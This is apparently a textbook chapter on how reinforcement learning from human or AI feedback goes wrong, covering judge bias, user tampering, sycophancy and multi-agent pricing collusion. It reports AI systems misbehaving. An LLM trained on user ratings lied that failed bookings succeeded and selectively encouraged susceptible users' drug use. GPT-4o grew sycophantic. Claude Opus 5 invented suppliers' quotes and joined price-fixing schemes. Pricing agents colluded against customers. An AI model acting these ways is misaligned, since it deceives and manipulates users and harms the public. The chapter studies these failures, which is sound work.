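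Some of these biases may favour the views of particular social groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' labels for content moderation with those of human raters and found that the models' labels were closer to those of some demographic groups than others. On one dataset, these groups differed from model to model. A company that replaces its judge with a newer one could therefore change whose views count without editing its principles.

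In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with each of five judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and dropping any answer on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better. Dropping disputed answers makes sense if one of the judges has made a mistake, as may often happen with science questions, but on a question where thoughtful people differ, it would remove the answers that reflect their disagreement.

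## When the agent can change the people who judge it

Voting rules and rubrics combine opinions that people already hold. An agent that deals with people repeatedly can change those opinions, which changes its later rewards. A chatbot might persuade someone that its advice is good, and a video app might teach viewers to like whatever is easiest to supply.

The argument that reinforcement learning encourages this has three premises:

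- The reward depends on people's reactions, such as clicks, minutes watched or presses of a thumbs-up button.
- The agent's actions affect how people will react later.
- Training gives weight to those later reactions.

If all three hold, the agent gains by changing people whenever the extra reward from the changed people exceeds the reward it gives up while changing them. The agent doesn't need to intend this or have any concept of a preference. With a discount factor of 0.9, the invented video app learned from minutes watched alone to hook Curious viewers.

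The conclusion is about which policy gets the most reward, and training may never find that policy. The argument also does not apply to some kinds of training. For example, RLVR on mathematics does not satisfy the first premise, because a checker gives the same reward whatever anyone thinks of the answer. Rewarding only the immediate reaction removes the third premise, but it protects people less than one might expect, because a reply can change a person's judgement before they score it.

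### A test for user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term *user tampering* for when a recommender changes people's preferences or opinions to get more reward. Their model represents the user's interests as a variable that the recommender never observes. Recommendations affect this variable, which in turn affects what the user clicks on later. Because the recommender's actions can affect its reward through the user's preferences, it could learn to tamper with them.

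To define whether an agent has learned it, they compare two policies. One is the policy $\pi$ that training produced. The other, $\pi'$, is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if

$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s) \quad \text{for at least one state } s.$$

The video app meets this definition. If nothing could make a Curious viewer Hooked, the app would show documentaries instead of clickbait.

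Researchers can run the test in a simulation but not on a live platform, where the second world doesn't exist. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each of five users 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Some studies of social media have reported that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more partisan. The simulation included this effect by having such posts raise users' chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

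A Q-learning agent learned to tamper with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, before returning to left-wing posts, which they clicked more often than before.

A simplified calculation shows why this increases clicks. Thirty left-wing posts with a 40% chance of a click get 12 clicks on average. Suppose showing ten right-wing posts first raises that chance to 75%. Those ten get one click on average and the 20 left-wing posts that follow get 15, for a total of 16. In a session of 18 posts or fewer, the agent would get fewer clicks this way than by showing only left-wing posts.

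The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not that one exists for real users, since the researchers wrote the rule that makes the simulated users more partisan.

The test also misses changes that bring the agent no advantage. Suppose an app shows people angry political videos because they click on them today, and the videos gradually make them angrier. The app passes the test if it would have shown the same videos even if nobody changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that covers such side effects. Under this definition, a policy influences people if they change differently from how they would have changed had the agent done nothing. A good language tutor influences students by either definition, so neither can separate harmful influence from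 useful influence.

### Which version of the person should judge

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning so that the reward function can change. At each step the person is in some *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods, and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The agent's actions can change the person's cognitive state. Every action can then receive several scores, one for each cognitive state the person could be in, and the designer has to choose which scores count.

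The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

| Action | Score from natural Bob | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and each step counts the score of the Bob who is present at that step. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, for a total of

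$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. Over three steps the scores are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. If the process never ends, influencing him scores higher at any discount factor above 0.55. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks use roughly this standard, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

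The result depends heavily on whose scores the designer counts. Here are the totals over three steps.

| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Counting only the initial Bob's scores protects him here, but it would harm him if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. The best policy would then keep him one, and if he changed his mind and asked the system to stop, it would try to change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

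An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can even change that person into someone who regrets the change. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets.

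Counting only the final scores gives the agent the most freedom, because earlier objections don't count. The agent can then gain reward by influencing Bob even in a single step, since Bob scores the change 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to ordinary RLHF, where a rater judges a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore earn a higher score by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

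We can defend the step-by-step scores by saying that Bob the conspiracy theorist really is pleased, and that his pleasure outweighs one bad moment, only if we assume that a score of 100 means the same to both Bobs. Comparing their scores this way also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could block the change by scoring it at −1,000, and the other Bob could restore it by raising his own scores. Combining the views of one person's different selves is like combining the views of different people, except that here the agent can affect whose views count.

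One of Carroll and colleagues' proposals allows the agent to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no agent. This rule is safe by design, but natural Bob and Bob the conspiracy theorist disagree about everything, so the agent may do nothing for either of them. Each of the eight standards the researchers compared either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful.

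### Shorter horizons and predicted preferences

A designer who can't settle which self should judge might try to remove the agent's incentive to change people by shortening its planning horizon. This works for Bob's system, which leaves him alone if it plans only two steps ahead. A short horizon also prevents the agent from learning any kind of influence that takes longer than that horizon.

But an agent with a short horizon also overlooks the harm its influence does later. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose users enjoy clickbait at first and then lose trust in the recommendations. An agent that looks one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because disillusioned users give lower rewards. According to the researchers, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The invented video app had the opposite problem,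 because its clickbait increased reward only later. Whether a longer horizon helps depends on whether badly served users eventually leave or get hooked.

Another approach is to estimate what the user likes before the agent has influenced them, and reward the agent for the clicks this unchanged user would have made. The agent would then get no extra reward for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Kasirzadeh and Evans see promise in the idea but point out that people also change on their own. If someone becomes interested in politics after starting university, a recommender that relies on last year's estimate will keep hiding political articles from them.

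The designer could update the estimate only for changes that would have happened without the agent. But these natural changes are difficult to tell from those the agent caused when someone has used the app every day for years. This approach also wouldn't help Derek. Without the agent he would remain an ambitious non-poet, and his ambition would still count in favour of pushing him into poetry. And a tutor or therapist that counts only natural changes gets no credit for helping anyone do better than they would have done alone.

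### Flattery and manipulation learned from users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects in language models. They repeatedly trained a small, already safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In therapy-like conversations, the users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and the users disliked hearing about errors but could not see the failure themselves.

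The model learned to encourage drug use and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This kept the approval of the other 98%, which the model would have lost by encouraging everybody. The selective model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

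Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, improved test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

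These results come from simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers chose, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to be informative. The experiments therefore mostly show a model finding people whose approval is easy to win, and provide less evidence about a model changing people to win their approval.

One setting did involve changing the users. They were undecided about, for example, trying a cigarette, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

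Meta has since trained a model on reactions from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can add to messages from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Meta then tested three versions on its users, with at least a million prompts for each.

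| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the larger weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Its helpfulness score fell by about 16%, compared with 4% for the other version. Its tone became more cheerful, and the number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

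The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, because only about one message in a thousand received a heart to begin with. The experiment also measured people's reactions, not whether their preferences had changed. It does show that a company can detect and increase such reactions on a live service, and that the reward is then open to hacking. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

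OpenAI had already had trouble with user feedback in a released product. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

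The update did well in automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because its measures included the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

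OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if flattered users eventually become annoyed or lose trust. It would help less if they come to depend on the flattery, because rewarding long-term satisfaction would then reward the model for making them dependent, just as it would reward Bob's system.

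### Where the flattery comes from

After this episode, a common explanation for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, was that human raters like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. The researchers examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies, and graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

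In two of the datasets, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, the difference was 1.5 points. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. One exception was in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where people favoured agreement by 23 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For the same kind of claim in the third dataset, whose raters came from five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points.

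A weak preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which more optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the base model's highest-scoring replies.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large the effect can be. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then about 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree about 76% of the time. The calculation assumes the replies are otherwise equally good, and a reward for accuracy could cancel the effect.

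Language models show some deference before they are trained on human ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with about seven or eight billion parameters. When a prompt contained a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the prompt attributed the answer to a professor rather than an unreliable source. Giving more weight to a professor's answer is a reasonable habit to learn from human text.

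In conversation, by contrast, the pretrained models largely kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, however confident it had been in them. This further training included supervised examples as well as human preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

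AI judges can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using scoring rules that an AI judge had written to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained using rules that played those values down. Placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models without further training. Companies that add memory to their chatbots therefore give them some of the information that Williams and colleagues' model used to single out susceptible users.

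Ratings from real conversations indicate more directly what such training would reward. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which a chatbot might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the distortion appeared to have actually happened, ratings were still above average for distorted beliefs, but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions.

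One plausible reason is that people who act on bad advice often find out it was bad, while people who have acquired a false belief still think it is true. If so, waiting longer before asking for feedback would correct some kinds of manipulation and reward others.

### Whether recommenders make people more extreme

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, has made the best-known claim about how this kind of learning affects society. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views click more predictably. This implies both that recommenders make people more extreme and that they do so because they have learned that it gets more clicks.

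Several field experiments bear on the first part. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes were not measurably more or less polarised than those of people who kept the ranked feed. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including how extreme people's views were.

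Other experiments have found effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how often about 1,250 users of the social network X saw hostile political posts. Seeing more or fewer of these posts moved people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, but the experiment altered their feeds for only ten days.

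An experiment on X suggests why removing a ranked feed may reveal so little about its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

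These results count against the idea that ranking algorithms quickly make most people extreme. But three months without an algorithm cannot undo years of using one, and an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed moved 2% of its users by 20 points and left the rest unchanged, the average would move by 0.4 points, too little for most of these studies to detect. The studies also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they couldn't measure how ranking affects what politicians and journalists choose to post.

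None of the experiments tests the second part of Russell's claim. They compare feeds that rank posts in different ways, and a feed can influence people without having learned to do so for later reward. The shift on X could be a side effect of promoting whatever people click on now. To find out, a platform would have to retrain its recommender so that changing people's preferences can't increase its reward, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, and compare the new policy with the original. So far, the evidence that recommenders learn to make people more extreme because it increases their reward comes from simulations.

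### Manipulation, teaching and persuasion

People pay teachers, doctors and fitness coaches to change them, so a ban on influencing people would rule out some of the most useful things an agent could do. Two cases from Carroll and colleagues show how difficult it is to write a rule that permits this kind of influence but forbids manipulation.

In the first case, Diana is tired and on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired. Once she has started exercising, she is glad of it and wants more, even at times when she will be tired again. The scores are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and 100 for each later one, so any formula that uses only these numbers must treat the trainer and the conspiracy theories alike. Many people would still approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

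The difference must lie in something the scores don't measure. Diana may have signed up for the trainer on a day when she was thinking clearly, and can presumably switch it off. The trainer can also tell her what it is doing and why without spoiling the effect. Bob never agreed to anything, and the theories work on him only as long as he doesn't recognise them as false. But if Diana never asked for a trainer, or has said that she needs rest, the nudges start to look like pestering, even if she is grateful later.

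The second case involves Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that calming her worries satisfies her more than reminding her of her plan. Eventually she eats fast food without guilt and is truly content. Her later approval can't settle whether the assistant treated her well, because the assistant produced that approval.

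Whether the reassurance was true matters a great deal. If her doctor had found that the risk was small, telling her so would be teaching, and she could check it. If the risk was serious, the assistant deceived her. But truth is not enough, because a true statement can still be used to hide something. The booking assistant may have been right that the weather in New York was terrible, but it mentioned the weather to keep the user from discovering a failed booking. A persuader can also present only the facts that favour one side, and we usually accept this from a lawyer or salesperson because we know whose side they are on.

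A developer could judge an agent's influence by checking whether its claims are true, whether it leaves out facts the user would want, whether the user agreed to this kind of influence, and whether the influence would still work if the user knew how it was done. All these checks require someone to examine the conversation and sometimes the facts outside it. The user would give the same final rating to honest reassurance as to a successful lie.

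## What happens when several agents learn from separate rewards

People usually change slowly in response to an agent, but another learning agent can behave quite differently after each round of its own training. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* is the study of several agents that learn in the same environment, where each agent's learning changes the conditions under which the others learn.

Suppose two agents choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time, and fixed rules $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ give the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The first agent controls only its own action, so the probabilities it experiences are

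$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\pi_2$ is the second agent's policy. The rules $T$ stay the same, but $P_1$ changes whenever training adjusts $\pi_2$. What the first agent learned last week may describe an opponent that no longer exists. In a fixed environment, Q-learning finds the best policy if it explores enough. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that no such guarantee covers several Q-learning agents that face one another.

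Suppose two delivery robots can each take a tunnel or a bridge. The bridge always allows 6 deliveries an hour. The tunnel allows 10 for a robot that has it to itself, but only 4 each if both use it. While both robots pick routes at random, the tunnel averages 7, so both learn to prefer it. It then yields 4, and both learn to prefer the bridge, which leaves the tunnel empty and worth 10 again. The best route for each robot depends on the other's policy. The robots may eventually settle on different routes, but each makes more deliveries if it is the one that gets the tunnel.

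### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

In a game such as Go, the rewards are opposed, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. A two-player game of this kind has a policy that guarantees at least a particular result against any opponent, and an agent can approach that policy by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The opponent's learning helps the agent by providing harder practice.

With *shared* rewards, every agent receives the same number, so none has a reason to work against the others. They can still learn to act in ways that earn less than they could. Suppose two robots each earn 10 if both lift a table, −10 if only one lifts and the table falls, and 0 if neither lifts. If the other robot lifts with probability $p$, lifting earns $20p - 10$ on average and standing still earns $-10p$. Lifting is better only if $p$ is above one third, so two robots that start by lifting a quarter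 of the time will learn not to lift.

*Mixed* rewards are partly in conflict and partly aligned. Two sellers both gain from high prices, but each gains more by undercutting the other. Most dealings between agents that represent different people or companies involve mixed rewards.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the weight on others

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two agents either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

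| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates with probability $p$, defecting earns $5p + (1-p)$ and cooperating earns $3p$. Defecting therefore earns $1 + p$ more, which is positive for any $p$, so two agents that each learn from their own payoff will end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

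This is a *social dilemma*, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define by a few inequalities in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Mutual cooperation has to be better for an agent than mutual defection, than cooperating with a defector, and than an even chance of exploiting the other agent or being exploited (here 3 against an average of 2.5). The agent must also have a reason to defect, either greed or fear. In the prisoner's dilemma it has both, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator (greed) and 1 instead of 0 against a defector (fear).

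A designer can change the outcome by adding $w$ times the other agent's payoff to each agent's reward:

- If the other cooperates, cooperating earns $3 + 3w$ and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is better when $w > 2/3$.
- If the other defects, cooperating earns $5w$ and defecting earns $1 + w$, so cooperating is better when $w > 1/4$.

When $w$ is above 2/3, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. For example, at $w = 0.5$, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 4.5, and cooperating with a defector earns 2.5 instead of 1.5.

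Choosing $w$ is a value judgment by the designer, since nothing in the game determines how much somebody else's gain should count against a loss to the agent's own side. People who send an agent to haggle over a used car may want $w$ to be zero, while a city that runs all its traffic lights with learning agents may want it to be 1. A generous agent is easy to exploit. If one agent has $w = 0.8$ and the other has $w = 0$, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 5. The total is higher than the 2 from mutual defection, but the defector gets all of it.

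Selfish agents can also cooperate if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting now earns 5 once and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $\gamma \geq 1/2$, so the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation, as $w$ did before.

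### Conflict learned over apples

Looking further ahead can also make agents more aggressive, as Leibo and colleagues found in a video game called Gathering. Two agents collected apples, each worth a reward of 1. They could also fire a beam, which earned nothing by itself, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while.

After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often where apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. Where apples were plentiful, they rarely fired at each other. Removing a rival brings reward only later, when the agent collects apples the rival would have taken, so agents with a higher discount factor fired more.

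In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught. Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

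Leibo and colleagues used very small networks, and neither agent reasoned about how the other was learning. Still, one of the skills the agents learned from reward was removing competitors, which qualifies the hope that reward will produce social skills.

### Pricing agents that learned to punish undercutting

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products. Each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous period's prices, and had a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers measured the result as

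$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}},$$

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms act as a single monopolist. Across a wide range of settings for learning and exploration, $\Delta$ came out between 70% and 90%.

The agents had no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. This response is a milder version of the punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents without memory, which could not punish, made only modest extra profits. Short-sighted agents also made little extra, and $\Delta$ fell to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. The extra profits shrank with more firms but remained substantial with three or four.

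The main dispute is whether this would happen in a real market. In a typical setting, the agents took 850,000 periods to settle. That is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 19 months at one price a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm's aims. It also objects that the firms must commit to the same algorithm and settings from the same moment, even though the first alternative rule tested in the paper earned more. To synchronise their software this closely, competitors would probably need an explicit cartel agreement.

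Others question whether the agents really learn to collude. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence*, show that prices can be high because agents explore poorly and haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, add that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit such agents, so better software might lower prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that this spurious collusion exists and study how the rate and type of exploration separate it from genuine collusion. Their 2020 experiments offer some evidence of genuine collusion, since in one closely studied setting about half the sessions ended with each agent playing a best response to the other.

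The choice of algorithm also affects the prices that agents reach. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. When both sellers used PPO, a common policy gradient method, prices moved towards competitive levels both in this market and in one with differing products.

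Field evidence suggests that the concern applies to real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with just two competing firms. Margins rose once both competitors used pricing software, but not when only one did. That pattern fits collusion better than it fits software that is merely good at estimating demand. However, firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the study doesn't show that the stations' programs learned to collude through reinforcement learning.

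### Language models that set prices and bargain

Language models weaken the objection about time, because they start with a great deal of information about markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work by Fish and colleagues in which such agents colluded, possibly faster than reinforcement learners. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, meaning that prices rise above the competitive level although nobody designed the agents to collude.

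Keppo and colleagues tested how well collusion persists when the sellers differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1 without training them on the pricing task, and prompted each agent to maximise profit over either a long or a short horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
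| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data between sellers weakened collusion, as the theory of punishment predicts. A short-sighted seller cares little about future retaliation, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to retaliate. But a difference in model size hardly weakened collusion. When a model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

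The software around a model can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the model does. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and named one price each period. Agents drifted towards competitive prices when they saw only a summary of past results and chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the prompt and the underlying model could miss the cause of high prices.

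In all these cases the agents cooperate with each other at the expense of outsiders. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose cooperating means charging a high price. Two sellers that cooperate gain a total of 4 over mutual defection. Their customers lose at least that much, and more if some of them stop buying, but the table leaves out these losses. Giving the two pricing agents a $w$ above 2/3 would make them treat each other better and form a cartel without any need for punishment.

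When agents bargain, their interests can also conflict with everyone else's. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated market, run by the company Andon Labs, in which language models competed as sellers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, then broke 11 of these truces across all runs, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. It once recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. Breaking a price truce may benefit customers, so an agent's reliability as a partner is a poor guide to whether it serves the public.

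### Teams with a common goal

Companies increasingly divide one job among several copies of a model. These agents have no conflicting interests, but the team can still act less safely than one agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

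One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them, at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the other 73 patients, the average comes to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

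With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's safety from the model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

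Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer completed its own module, and often none ran the whole program on real data. Even when one saw that patients would die, it was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. The language model that labelled these behaviours already knew each run's result, which may have influenced its labels, though it had to support them with quotations. The same explanation fit the news task less well.

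Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. This brought sepsis results back to the level of a single agent, though one model remained 8 points behind on the news task.

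### Teams that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send messages. The researchers tested up to five models, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table gives average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of patients handled successfully.

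| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Full clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% and 2%. But in the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

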